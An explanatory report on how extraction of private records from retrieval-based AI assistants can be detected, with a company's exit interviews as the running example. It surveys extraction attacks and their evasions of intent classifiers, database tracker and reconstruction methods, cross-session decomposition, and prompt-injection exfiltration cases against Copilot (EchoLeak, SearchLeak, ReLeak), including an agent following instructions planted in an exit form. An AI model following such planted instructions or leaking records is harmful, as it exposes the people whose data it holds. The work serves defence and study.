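The raw policies barely helped until a model had organised them. The biggest change was in out-of-scope requests, most of which the classifier had previously passed as benign. In the case of the exit interviews, if the profile defines the assistant's job as supplying themes, then a request for everyone's exact words is out of scope. The system can treat it that way without deciding whether the analyst is stealing data or preparing a presentation.

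A language model wrote the test requests, so the results call for some caution. Also, because the profile describes the agent's job, it would not by itself distinguish a sales analyst from an HR analyst.

A stated purpose is much weaker evidence, since anyone can invent one, but it becomes useful when it conflicts with the rest of the request. For example, someone who says they are preparing a chart of reasons for leaving has no obvious need for staff numbers.

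The destination can also make a request improper. In an example from *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), an agent is allowed to read an old email to summarise it, but not to include it in a request to an analytics service. Honest users can cause such leaks too. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to debug an application and email a report to a teammate. The agent does what the user wanted, but also sends sensitive data along with the report.

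A check on destinations needs to know which recipients are acceptable. One detector looked only for an agent that recalled stored information and then sent something, which is much of what an office assistant does. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) reports that researchers ran the detector on harmless sessions about things like meeting times and project deadlines. It flagged 52% to 58% of the sessions that involved recalling stored facts, and 76% or more for some models. The researchers had earlier published a false positive rate for the detector, but they had measured it on failed attacks rather than ordinary use.

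### Disguises that fit in one request

A requester who knows the signs of extraction can avoid the obvious ones, for example by asking for a "summary" as long as the source. A 900-word summary of a 900-word interview can keep every event in order. A system can catch this by comparing the requested length with the length of the source. However, a lawyer may legitimately want a very full summary of a witness statement, and a long summary of 200 interviews may still be mostly themes.

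The length of the answer isn't a useful sign of extraction if the request covers a single record. "Summarise the interview with the warehouse supervisor who left in May" could produce two sentences, both about one identifiable person. The supervisor's replacement might ask in good faith, to learn what needs fixing, but the answer would still break the company's promise to the supervisor.

A table can keep every fact in a file but almost none of its wording. If each row is a departing employee and the columns give department, month, manager, complaint and next employer, the requester has rebuilt the file. Qi and colleagues found a similar effect when they stored medical conversations and emails as short statements linking two things by a relation. Attackers recovered more private information per unit of text than from the original records, because the statements left out the padding. An analyst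 who wants to count complaints by department needs a table with one row per department, not one per employee.

Translating text or re-encoding it in another notation or alphabet changes nearly every word but keeps almost all of the content, so either can defeat a check that looks for the source's wording in the answer. Such requests can also be legitimate, since a French-speaking HR manager may need a translation and a developer may need a machine-readable format. A better test is whether the requester would be allowed to have the same content in plain English. If not, they shouldn't get it in another language or format either.

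The requester can also lie about who they are or why they are asking. *AirGapAgent* (2024) calls this context hijacking. For example, an adversary might pose as a healthcare provider to get a user's medical data from the user's agent. This works because the agent should share the data in some circumstances, and the adversary only has to imitate them. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) cites a test called ConVerse, which placed malicious requests inside plausible conversations between agents and produced privacy violations in up to 88% of cases. Those conversations ran over several turns, so the figure is not a rate for single requests. A system can check a claimed role against the staff directory, but it usually can't look up a motive.

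### What a classifier can read in an attack query

Qi and colleagues, who provide the broadest comparison of extraction attacks and defences, divide an attack query into two parts. The INFORMATION part steers the retrieval system towards the records the attacker wants, and the COMMAND part tells the model to reproduce whatever the system fetched. In the exit-interview case, a phrase about managers in the northern region would retrieve certain interviews, and an instruction to copy would put them in the answer.

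An attacker can succeed at only one of the two parts, reaching many records and getting the agent to copy them. The attacker might reach hundreds of records but get only refusals, or get perfect copies of the same three records again and again.

The benchmark covers six attacks, which differ mainly in how they steer retrieval. Five use the same command to copy. The sixth, IKEA, asks ordinary-looking questions instead.

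| Attack | What the defender sees | Distinct records reached, no defence | With a similarity threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | Grammatical but random sentences | 11.7% | 6.0% |
| Random tokens | Unrelated fragments of words | 20.3% | 11.2% |
| Random embedding | Odd strings of words, tuned to resemble ordinary English to the retriever | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| DGEA | Odd strings of words, aimed away from records already obtained | 60.9% | 24.0% |
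| CopyBreak | Natural sentences, some of which continue passages already obtained | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| IKEA | Ordinary questions about the subject | 24.5% | 31.3% |

Each percentage is the share of fetched records that were distinct, averaged over the benchmark's four collections, which range from medical questions to *Harry Potter*. The percentages cover what reached the model's prompt, before the model wrote anything. IKEA's figure probably rose under the threshold because the system fetched fewer poor matches, which made the total smaller.

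Qi and colleagues tested four defences against each attack:

- **Query Block** asks a language model whether the query is malicious and rejects it before retrieval if the answer is yes.
- **Threshold** discards passages that are not similar enough to the query, even if nothing closer exists.
- **System Block** gives the answering model a standing instruction not to reveal raw or private information.
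- **Summary** tells the answering model to summarise the passages and include only what the question needs.

The threshold worked best against the strange-looking queries, which tended to match everything poorly. Their similarity scores clustered around 0.2, compared with about 0.4 for CopyBreak and IKEA. A threshold of 0.5 or more stopped nearly every attack but also removed passages that honest users needed.

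System Block reduced leakage from most attacks but was less effective against IKEA, whose questions rarely elicited anything the model identified as sensitive.

On a Vietnamese medical collection, summarising cut the overlap in wording for the random-token attack from 100% to about 4%. But Lyu and colleagues found that even with summarising, 40% to 87% of attack queries on their medical collection leaked at least one piece of personal information. The studies used different models and attacks, but they also measured different things, and a summary that drops nearly all the original wording can still include a phone number.

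Query Block stopped most of the attacks that command copying but failed against the IKEA attack. Its classifier receives only the text of the query, so it can detect malice only when the wording reveals it. A command to reproduce everything is easy to spot, and few honest users would write one. But a curious manager and someone collecting the interviews a piece at a time could both ask, "What do warehouse staff say about night shifts?" A better classifier would not help much, because the text doesn't show which of them is asking.

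The tradeoff is that IKEA recovers less of the source's wording. On the Vietnamese collection, its answers overlapped with the source by only about 2%, even with no defence. An overlap that low would satisfy an owner who only wants to protect the wording, but not the company with the exit interviews.

Qi and colleagues generated the answers with models that are now old: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, all released in 2024. It is unclear whether newer models would reproduce more text or less, since they may be better at refusing but also better at following an instruction to copy. In the benchmark, the two GPT models were more capable than the small open ones and reproduced more text when told to.

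### Newer models and better-hidden commands

*LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested similar attacks on newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash from late 2025. Each attack had 200 queries, and its score was the number of distinct passages it extracted as a percentage of the most it could have extracted. On the Enron emails, the strongest attack scored 88.3% against Gemini 3 Flash and 83.2% against GPT-5.1, but only 6.8% against the older DeepSeek-V3. Models that were better at following instructions tended to leak more (a correlation of 0.58). However, the correlation is moderate and based on a small number of models, and another attack did very well against DeepSeek-V3, so newer models don't always leak more.

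They also found that total leakage was close to the share of queries that triggered a leak multiplied by the share of possible passages that the attack reached. If half the queries trigger a leak and the attack reaches 60% of the possible passages, it will extract roughly 30% of them. This matches the division into INFORMATION and COMMAND, so a classifier that blocks the command can bring leakage close to zero even if it does nothing about retrieval.

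Zhang and colleagues tested an intent detector against attacks that used familiar commands. The detector ran on GPT-4.1 mini and screened queries to a system that answered financial questions with DeepSeek-V3. If it judged a query unsafe, it removed the suspicious instruction and let the rest through. Leakage fell below 1% for five of the six attacks and to 2% for the other. The researchers attribute the detector's success to words such as "repeat" and "verbatim", which are easy to find.

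They then replaced the commands with instructions that presented the copying as a step in an ordinary task. With the detector still running, the attacks extracted between 11% and 60% of the maximum. One attack, which had leaked 57.5% with no defence and 0.2% with the detector, leaked 59.6% once its command was disguised.

The detector stopped IKEA along with other attacks, which seems to contradict the benchmark by Qi and colleagues. But Zhang and colleagues had added a command to copy, so that they could measure IKEA in the same way as the other attacks, and this gave the detector something to find. Together, the two results suggest that these classifiers recognise the wording of a command much better than they recognise an attempt at extraction.

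Requesters can also revise a refused request and try again. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, tested a model-based intent filter against automated attackers that use each refusal as a hint for revising their prompts. The attackers succeeded in 77% to 98% of cases without the filter and 48% to 78% with it, though they were designed to elicit harmful content rather than stored records.

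### ControlNET: comparing a request with earlier ones

Another approach skips the question of what an attack looks like and asks whether a query resembles what this user normally sends. Yao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *ControlNet*, compare queries by their activations, the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes text. The system, ControlNET, works like this:

1. It collects earlier legitimate queries from each client, meaning a user or a role, and records their activations. These queries are the client's anchors.
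2. When a new query q arrives, it records the activations for q at the same layer of the model, f(q).
3. It adds up the squared distances from the new query to the anchors, Σ‖f(q) − f(qⱼ)‖².
4. If the total is too large, it treats the query as malicious. In practice a small decision-tree classifier sets the boundary.

Yao and colleagues tested this on three small, now dated models (Llama 3 8B, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B) and reported accuracy and AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious query gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen legitimate one, so guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1.

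| Threat | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Queries designed to make the model disclose private data | 0.984–0.996 | 0.990–0.996 |
| Staff in one role asking for another role's records | 0.909–0.915 | 0.67–0.72 |

The AUROC for the attacks in the first row is high, but it fell by more than 0.1 when the researchers replaced five words in each query with synonyms. ControlNET also tended to work better with the model's early layers, which stay closer to the raw input. Both findings suggest that ControlNET was partly recognising the vocabulary of known attacks.

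The second row is closer to the exit-interview problem. It comes from a hospital dataset with four roles: medical practitioners, accountants, logistics administrators and HR managers. An AUROC above 0.9 means that improper queries usually scored higher than proper ones. But accuracy depends on a single cutoff score, and at that cutoff the system misclassified about three queries in ten. Yao and colleagues attribute these errors to the similarity between the material that different roles work with. Synonyms made little difference here, presumably because rewording an accountant's question about patients doesn't change its subject.

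An analyst who is after the transcripts would be harder still to catch, because an honest analyst would also ask about exit interviews. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that ControlNET controls access by topic and cannot filter at the level of words. An honest analyst who moves to a new project will also ask about unfamiliar topics, which could look suspicious. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model through an outside provider generally don't have.

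### Why most flagged requests are honest

Even a good classifier will mostly flag honest people if extraction is rare. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is an attempt at extraction, and that a classifier catches 90% of these attempts and wrongly flags 2% of honest requests. The figures are invented, but the classifier would be a respectable one. Out of 100,000 requests:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
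|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

Of the 2,088 requests the classifier flagged, 90 are extraction, or about 4.3%. The rest come from people doing their jobs. The share is low because extraction is very rare among all requests. A flagged request is still 43 times as likely to be extraction as a request picked at random.

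The general formula is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once one has seen the evidence. Write E for extraction, H for an honest request and F for a flag. Then:

P(E | F) = P(F | E) × P(E) / [P(F | E) × P(E) + P(F | H) × P(H)]

Here P(E | F) is the probability of extraction given a flag. With the numbers above, it is 0.9 × 0.001 / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999), which is again 0.043.

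The rule is easier to use with odds. Before the flag, the odds of extraction are 1 to 999. The flag multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.02 = 45, giving 45 to 999, or about 1 to 22. This multiplier, the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of a sign as evidence by dividing how often it appears in extraction requests by how often it appears in honest ones. An ordinary question of the kind IKEA uses has a ratio close to 1, so it barely changes the odds.

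If a second check had the same ratio and its errors were independent of the first's, two flags would bring the odds to 2,025 to 999, a probability of about 67%. But real checks seldom err independently. A request for quotations is both an unusual operation and a demand for exact wording, so an honest communications officer would set off both checks with one sentence. Multiplying the ratios would then count the same evidence twice.

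The starting rate of malicious requests matters just as much, and it is usually much higher in benchmarks than in an office. In the test set that Copty and colleagues built, 185 of the 887 requests were malicious, or 21%. At that rate, the imaginary classifier would be right about 92% of the requests it flagged, compared with 4.3% in the company. A buyer who sees only the benchmark figure will greatly overestimate how often the flags are right in an office. If the company had reason to think that 1 in 20 requests from a certain account was an attempt at extraction, perhaps because someone had reported the password stolen, a flag on that account would be right about 70% of the time.

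Catching more of the extraction attempts barely increases the share of flags that are correct. If a classifier caught every attempt but still flagged 2% of honest requests, about 4.8% of its flags would be correct. For half its flags to be correct at the original catch rate, it would have to flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 honest requests.

The company can partly solve this without a better classifier. If honest staff who need quotations or staff numbers could apply through a form, fewer of them would ask the assistant. Suppose this cut the share of honest requests that the classifier flags from 2% to 0.2%. About 31% of the flagged requests would then be extraction, and someone could realistically review each one, because there would be about 290 flags per 100,000 requests, down from 2,088.

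## Following requests as they add up

A check that evaluates each request without considering earlier ones can miss someone who extracts the exit interviews through many requests, none of which would look odd alone. Database researchers encountered this problem in the 1970s, when hospitals and census offices wanted to release totals and averages without revealing anyone's record.

Suppose a database reports average salaries for groups but never one person's salary. The average for a team of 12 is 62,000, so the team earns 744,000 in total. Without one member, the average is 61,000, so the other 11 earn 671,000 in total. The missing member therefore earns 744,000 − 671,000 = 73,000. This method is called differencing. Both answers describe groups of more than ten people, and neither reveals the salary on its own.

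In *Data Security*, Denning and Denning separate access controls, which regulate the data a user may read, from inference controls, which stop people from deducing confidential facts through planned sequences of questions. *Secure Databases* (1979) makes the same point about access control and adds that even mechanisms that track where a piece of information came from have "no notion of a history of information already given out".

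### Trackers: getting round a minimum group size

The obvious defence is for the database to refuse questions about small groups. It must also refuse questions about nearly everyone, because subtracting the total for everyone but Dodd from the total for everyone gives Dodd's figure. If the database has n records and the minimum group size is k, it answers only questions about groups of k to n − k people.

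*The Tracker*, a 1979 paper by Denning, Denning and Schwartz, showed that this rule rarely works. A tracker is a group that a requester uses to pad out a question about one person. In the paper's example, a database covers the 12 employees of an invented college and k = 2, so it answers only questions about groups of 2 to 10. Dodd is the only woman among the computer science professors, and the database refuses a question about her alone. But it will report that the five women earn $90,000 in total, and that the four who are not computer science professors earn $75,000. Dodd earns the difference, $15,000.

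That tracker works only for Dodd. A general tracker works for anyone in the database, and any group T with between 2k and n − 2k members will do. The college has seven men, which is within the range of 4 to 8, so "men" can serve as T:

1. The requester adds the men's total ($104,000) to the women's ($90,000) to get the total for everyone, $194,000.
2. The requester asks for the total of everyone who is a man or a female computer science professor, which is $119,000.
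3. The requester asks for the total of everyone who is a woman or a female computer science professor, which is $90,000.
4. The last two totals add up to $209,000. They count Dodd twice and everyone else once, so subtracting $194,000 leaves her $15,000.

If q(C) is the total for a small, forbidden group C and Q is the total for everyone, then q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − Q for any group T.

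A larger minimum does not solve the problem. General trackers can exist until the minimum exceeds a quarter of the records, and a method that uses a pair of groups works up to a third. Beyond that, the database refuses so many questions that it is little use for statistics, and trackers for particular people may still work. A requester could also easily find a tracker by guessing. Denning and colleagues cite a result by Jan Schlörer that often more than 99% of the possible groups are trackers if the values in each category are equally common.

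The theme table for the exit interviews has the same weakness if the analyst can combine its filters freely. If only one person left the northern sales team, the analyst can find out whether that person complained about pay by taking the number of pay complaints in all of sales and subtracting the number in sales outside the north.

### Reconstruction from blurred answers

The database could instead make its answers less exact, for instance by adding a random error to each count. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains a 2003 result by Dinur and Nissim on how large the errors must be to prevent someone from reconstructing the data.

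In this model, each of n people has one secret with a yes-or-no value, such as whether they complained about their manager. The attacker knows enough about everyone to tell them apart and can ask how many people in a group have a "yes". Each answer may be wrong by up to αn people. The attacker asks about every possible group, then picks any list of secrets that fits all the answers to within that error. The list is wrong for at most 4αn people, whatever the errors were. If each answer is off by at most 5% of the n people, the list is right for at least 80% of them.

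To see why, suppose the list were wrong for more than 4αn people. Then more than 2αn of them must be wrong in the same direction, say, listed as "no" when the truth is "yes". The attacker has asked about exactly that group. The group's true count and the count implied by the list differ by more than 2αn. But the database's answer is within αn of both counts, so the two can differ by at most 2αn, which means a list with that many errors could not have fitted the answers.

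With 200 leavers and errors of up to 10 people, the attack would guess wrong for at most 40 of them. Being right for 80% means little when the secret is rare. If 10% of the leavers were ill, guessing that nobody was ill would be right for 90%. The attack also needs 2²⁰⁰ questions, which is too many to ask. Dinur and Nissim's second attack is practical. It asks a number of random questions proportional to the number of people, then finds a list that fits the answers by linear programming, a standard method for satisfying many inequalities at once. It works only if the errors are well below the square root of the number of people, which is about 14 for 200 people.

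Some of the same researchers have reconstructed data from Diffix, a commercial system that was supposed to prevent this. The US Census Bureau ran a larger demonstration in 2018, which led it to adopt differential privacy for the 2020 census. Differential privacy adds enough randomness that the published results would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's record. Cohen and colleagues quote Dwork and Roth's textbook for the general lesson that "overly accurate answers to too many questions" destroy privacy. An owner therefore has to limit how many questions the system answers, how accurately it answers them, or both.

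### Checking each question against earlier answers

Query auditing means keeping a record of past answers and using it to decide whether the next one is safe. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* lists flexibility and "maximum information" as advantages of auditing over other protections, since an auditor needs to refuse only the questions whose answers, combined with earlier ones, would reveal protected data.

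The crudest version refuses any question about a group that shares more than a few records with the group in an earlier question. This stops trackers, but Denning and Schlorer's *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (1983) dismisses it as having no practical interest. Honest studies need overlapping groups, such as all staff and then the men and women separately. Once the database had released a figure for everyone, it would have to refuse almost every other question.

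A better version is the "audit expert" of Chin and Ozsoyoglu, which treats each question about a total as a row of numbers with one column per person. The row has a 1 for everyone in the group and a 0 for everyone else. In the salary example, the first row has twelve 1s, and the second has eleven 1s and a 0. Subtracting the second row from the first leaves a single 1, so answering both questions would reveal one person's exact salary. The audit expert does this arithmetic before it answers and refuses the second question. The computation for each question grows with the square of the number of records, but it is trivial for 200 records.

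The audit expert protects only exact values, so a requester might still learn that someone earns between 72,000 and 74,000. It doesn't protect groups of two, in which either person can subtract their own salary from the total to get the other's. An unimportant early question can also block an important later one. If the database audits each user separately, two colleagues can ask one question each and combine the answers.

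A refusal can reveal information. Suppose someone has learned from a database that three people's bonuses total 15,000, and now asks for the largest. If the largest is 5,000, all three must have received exactly 5,000, so the database's auditor refuses to answer. If the largest were any higher, the answer wouldn't show who got what, so the auditor would give it. The refusal therefore reveals all three bonuses. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2013) call their remedy simulatable auditing in *Denials leak information*. The auditor decides whether to answer from the earlier questions and answers and the new question, without using the new answer (*Query Auditing*, lecture slides, University of Texas at Austin). The requester could have predicted the refusal, so it tells them nothing. However, the auditor must then refuse the question about the largest bonus whatever the true figure is. Similarly,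 if an AI agent declines to summarise an interview only when the interview mentions an illness, its refusal reveals that an illness was mentioned.

### Forty summaries of five interviews

An analyst can collect details from all 200 exit interviews without arithmetic by asking for a summary of a different five in each of 40 requests. Each request resembles ordinary work, but a summary of five interviews has room for something specific to each person, such as one employee's move abroad to care for a parent.

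Differencing also works on text, though less reliably. The analyst could request a summary of five interviews and then a summary of only four of them. If a complaint is missing from the second summary, it probably came from the person left out. But a model may word a summary differently each time, so the complaint might also have disappeared by chance, and the analyst would have to repeat the comparison to be sure.

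That looseness also makes defense harder. Nobody can reduce a summary to a row of 1s and 0s, so no equivalent of the audit expert could prove a set of summaries safe. A system can only estimate how much it has revealed, and it needs more than one measure. A limit on overlap alone would allow all 40 summaries because they share no interviews, while a limit on coverage alone would allow the two summaries used for differencing because they cover only 2.5% of the interviews.

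Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Silent Leaks* that reaching a share α of N records takes at least αN/K requests when each request fetches K records. At five interviews per request, reaching all 200 takes at least 40 requests. If the company allowed ten such requests a month, an analyst could reach at most 50 interviews in that time, however they worded the requests. This monthly limit should apply only to answers about small groups, because one honest question about themes may draw on all 200 interviews.

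### What a monitor can track

A session is a series of requests by one requester that the system evaluates together. A monitor can measure several possible signs of extraction across a session, but honest work can also produce each of them.

| What the monitor tracks | Extraction it can reveal | Honest work that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the store touched | Small summaries that eventually cover every interview | The annual retention review |
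| New records per request | Each request reaches interviews that the earlier ones missed | Someone works through a pile in order |
| Overlap between requests | The same group with and without one person | An analyst compares men with women, or corrects a filter |
| Narrowing scope | All of sales, then the north, then whoever left in March | An investigator follows up a complaint |
| Departure from the requester's habits | An account that handled payroll starts asking about interviews | An employee changes jobs or covers for a colleague |

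The company can account for some of these patterns in advance. If HR registers the retention review and names the people working on it, high coverage by those people is no longer surprising, and the same coverage by anyone else stands out more.

A monitor can also count flags from a check on single requests. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*, suggest this for CanaryRAG, their detector, which plants marker strings in retrieved passages and looks for them in the output. They would block a requester only after k flags within a window of W requests. If each honest request has a probability p of a false flag, and the flags are independent, the chance of wrongly blocking an honest requester is:

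P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(W, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(W − i), summed from i = k to W

CanaryRAG wrongly flagged at most 0.15% of honest queries in tests. At that rate, blocking after three flags in 100 requests would stop about 1 honest requester in 2,000. With the hypothetical classifier that wrongly flags 2% of honest requests, the same rule would stop about a third of honest requesters. The company would have to wait for eight flags to reduce that to roughly 1 in 1,000.

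The assumption of independence is generous, because a communications officer who needs quotations today will probably need them next week.

### IKEA: extraction through ordinary questions

IKEA, the attack that got past the query classifier in the benchmark by Qi and colleagues, is rarely flagged because it asks only ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues designed it for an attacker who has the same access as any other user and knows only the system's general subject, such as medicine. The attacker starts with words related to the subject and asks a natural question about each. The attacker then uses the answers to choose the next questions, avoiding words that led to refusals or irrelevant answers, moving from useful answers to neighbouring topics, and changing direction when the answers start to repeat.

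They tested it with 256 questions on each of five collections. One set of defences worked on the input and combined an intent detector, a keyword filter and a standing instruction to the model. A separate defence blocked any answer whose wording overlapped too much with a retrieved passage. The input defences completely stopped the three older attacks in the comparison, all of which rely on suspicious-looking queries. They made little difference to IKEA on most collections:

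| Collection | Questions answered | Distinct records per retrieval slot | Overlap with source wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations | 92% | 88% | 0.27 |
| *Harry Potter* | 77% | 65% | 0.27 |
| Pokémon | 59% | 56% | 0.29 |
| General-knowledge passages | 86% | 63% | 0.25 |
| Legal contracts | 93% | 58% | 0.13 |

These results are for Llama 3.1 8B with the input defences on. The output check did no better, because IKEA's answers rarely repeat enough of the source to trigger it. On the medical conversations with no defence, the wording overlap was 0.28 for IKEA and 0.96 for one of the older attacks.

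The first two columns of figures are less alarming than they sound. Wang and colleagues call the share of questions answered the attack success rate, but an honest user's answered questions would count as successes too. The next column gives the number of different records reached, divided by the number of places the system had to fill with records. If the system fetched four records for each of 256 questions, it would fill 1,024 places, and 88% would mean about 900 different records, less than 1% of the medical collection's 112,000 rows. The claim that IKEA "extracts over 91% of text chunks" is therefore easy to misread as a share of the whole store. A store of 200 interviews is much more exposed, since 256 questions that fetched five interviews each would fill 1,280 places.

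Qi and colleagues used nearly the same measure and got only 24.5% for IKEA with no defence, averaged over four collections. The two studies used different settings, and the gap suggests that the attack's efficiency depends heavily on those settings. An attack that takes little skill can also partly succeed. On the medical collection, questions that a model brainstormed about the subject, without using earlier answers, scored 45%.

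Wang and colleagues also tried to detect IKEA. They trained one detector on sequences of queries, the kind of monitoring a session allows, and based another on ControlNET, which compares a query's activations with earlier ones. Both caught nearly every session or query from two older attacks. When set to flag 10% of honest use, the first caught only 24% of those from IKEA, and the second caught 11%. A flag from the first therefore multiplies the odds of extraction by 2.4, and a flag from the second by 1.1, which is almost no evidence.

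Adding randomness to retrieval worked somewhat better. A differentially private method of choosing records cut IKEA's score from 93% to 55% on the medical collection, but only from 85% to 75% on *Harry Potter*. It also gave the model about a fifth fewer records on both collections, which could worsen answers to legitimate requests. Mixing in unrelated documents weakened the attack more, but on the Pokémon collection, replacing a tenth of the retrieved documents reduced the system's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 94% to zero.

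To test whether the answers were useful, the researchers built copies of the systems from them. For Pokémon, they stored the answers to 512 questions in a new retrieval system and tested it on material from 1,000 entries. With the input defences on during the attack, the copy got 43% of multiple-choice questions right, while copies built from two older attacks got none right. They do not report the original system's score on that test. For the medical collection, the test was to name a condition from its symptoms. The original system was right 41% of the time, the copy 38%, and copies from the older attacks 5% to 17%. They report no score for the model without any documents, so it is hard to tell how much of the 38% came from the stolen material rather than from what the model already knew.

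Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3 answered the questions, and GPT-4o wrote them. All three models date from 2024, so current models might produce different figures. They would not obviously be safer, because the attack requires only a system that answers ordinary questions well.

### Whether a paraphrase counts as extraction

Xie and colleagues do not regard IKEA as an attempt to reconstruct a document store. They argue that a paraphrase loses the original's order, structure and technical detail, which no later processing can restore. The attacker also cannot easily tell a faithful paraphrase from something the model made up. In their tests, they count a passage as recovered only if the output overlaps with its wording by more than 0.5 and scores above 0.85 for similarity of meaning. IKEA's overlap averages 0.13 to 0.29, far below the first threshold.

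Wang and colleagues focus on what the attacker can do with the answers. They reason that if a copy performs about as well as the original, the attacker has taken what the owner paid for, even if no sentence was copied. They note that the large knowledge bases DBpedia and YAGO cost about $5 million and $10 million to build.

The disagreement is mostly about what the owner wants to protect. Xie and colleagues are right if it is wording, since IKEA's answers contain little of it, but Wang and colleagues are right if it is knowledge. The diagnosis test shows that a system can reuse paraphrased material, and the copy came within three points of the original despite the risk of invented details. Xie and colleagues partly concede this by advising owners not to put highly confidential material, such as a secret chemical process, into any retrieval system.

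Neither side measured whether an answer reveals a fact about one person, which is what matters most for the exit interviews. Xie and colleagues say they aim to prevent large-scale reconstruction and do not guarantee the privacy of any individual fact or record. They add, correctly, that asking for facts one at a time is a very inefficient way to rebuild a store, but a curious manager may want only one fact.

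### Aims split across separate chats

All of this monitoring depends on the system seeing related requests together. A requester can prevent this by starting a new chat for each part of the job. Liao, Wang and colleagues studied this tactic in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (August 2026). They looked at harmful requests in general, so their figures apply only loosely to data theft.

Researchers had a model break each of 600 harmful aims into five innocent-looking questions. Eight other models received these questions separately, and the first model combined their answers. The eight models answered about 90% of the questions without any refusal. GPT-5.2 fully refused 1.8% of them and partly refused 19.2%, but its partial answers could still be useful once combined.

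Their defence searches a bank of past questions for others that might serve the same aim. Ordinary search is poor at this because the questions may look unrelated. Someone planning to sell fake concert tickets might ask separately about ticket security features, home printing, photographs for online listings and resale sites. So the researchers trained a small retrieval model to place questions with a shared aim near one another. A second model then checks whether the new question and its neighbours add up to something harmful.

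More context helped the defence catch questions that belonged to harmful aims. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, it caught 49.5% of them when it retrieved one neighbour and 76.5% when it retrieved five. With five neighbours, about 91% of its alarms were correct, but as with single requests, that share would be much lower in an office where harmful aims are rare.

The retrieval model made the most errors when similar questions had different aims. When the researchers mixed the test questions into 50,000 real chatbot queries, its top result had the right aim 95.7% of the time. This fell to 77.2% after they added, for each test question, five similar-looking questions with other aims. Questions about exit interviews would resemble the harder test, because everyone who uses the assistant asks about the same few subjects.

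Data theft gives the defender one advantage, because the system can identify the records it used for each answer and use them to link requests without guessing the aim of each one. The company could list the interviews used in each employee's small-group answers and keep that list across chats. Two analysts who took 100 interviews each would still get past the limit unless the company counted them together, in which case honest colleagues would use up one another's allowance. The list would also be sensitive, since it would show who had been asking about whom. But it would contain only record numbers and dates, whereas the defence that Liao and colleagues propose has to store and search the text of everyone's past questions.

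## When hidden instructions turn an honest summary request into a leak

An honest analyst might ask an AI agent to summarize why people left the sales team. If one departing employee used the comments box of the exit form to tell any AI reading it to send the other interviews to an outside address, the agent could leak them even if it judged the analyst correctly.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains why a model might follow the leaver's instructions. The model receives the request and the fetched documents as one sequence of text, and it can't reliably tell which instructions came from the user. Willison adds that models don't behave the same way every time, so planted text that fails once may work later.

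### What a log would show

A log of the leak might contain these entries, in this order:

| Log entry | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| An exit form arrives with a long comment | Some leavers have a lot to say |
| Weeks later, the analyst asks why people left sales | This is the honest request |
| The retrieval system fetches twelve passages, one of them from that form | The leaver worked in sales |
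| The agent searches again, this time for interviews outside sales | Agents often search more than once |
| The agent's answer includes an image with a very long web address | Some answers include charts |
| The analyst's browser requests that address from an unfamiliar server | Browsers load images all day |

The analyst's question doesn't explain the extra search or the long address. An address can carry text. To load an image, a browser sends the full address to the server, which normally records it. If the agent has put part of an interview into the address, whoever runs the server can read that text, even if no image exists.

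### From EchoLeak to ReLeak

Security researchers have demonstrated versions of this sequence against Microsoft 365 Copilot three times since 2025.

In January 2025, Aim Labs reported a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that it called EchoLeak. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions that led Copilot to put private data into the address of a link. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the user did not have to open the email or click anything, and neither users nor administrators would have seen a sign of the leak. Willison (2025) noted on 11 June that Microsoft had rolled out the fix, and Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

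SearchLeak, which the security company Varonis disclosed in June 2026, needed one click. Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, describes a link to a genuine Microsoft address that opened Copilot's search page with the attacker's instructions already in the search box. Copilot then searched the victim's mailbox and wrote an answer containing an image. Two safeguards should have stopped the data from leaving:

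- A filter turned images in Copilot's answers into harmless text, but only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as Copilot wrote it, so it had already requested the image.
- The page could load images only from approved sites. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was one of them, and it has a feature that fetches an image from any address it receives. Bing therefore passed the data on to the attacker's server.

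*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, describes three more attacks from the team behind EchoLeak, which is now part of Cato Networks. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each attack began with an email the victim never opened. When the victim later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot fetched the email and followed the instructions in it.

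| Attack | What the user did | How the data left | Fix | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Used Copilot normally | Address of a link | Rolled out by 11 June 2025 | Microsoft found none |
| SearchLeak | Clicked one link | Address of an image, through Bing | In place by 24 June 2026 | Varonis mentions none |
| ReLeak: code | Asked an ordinary question | Code that Copilot ran contacted an outside server | 17 September 2026 | Cato knows of none |
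| ReLeak: files | Asked an ordinary question | Link in an Office or PDF file that Copilot created | 11 November 2026 | Cato knows of none |
| ReLeak: images | Asked an ordinary question | Address of an image, through Bing | 15 November 2026 | Cato knows of none |

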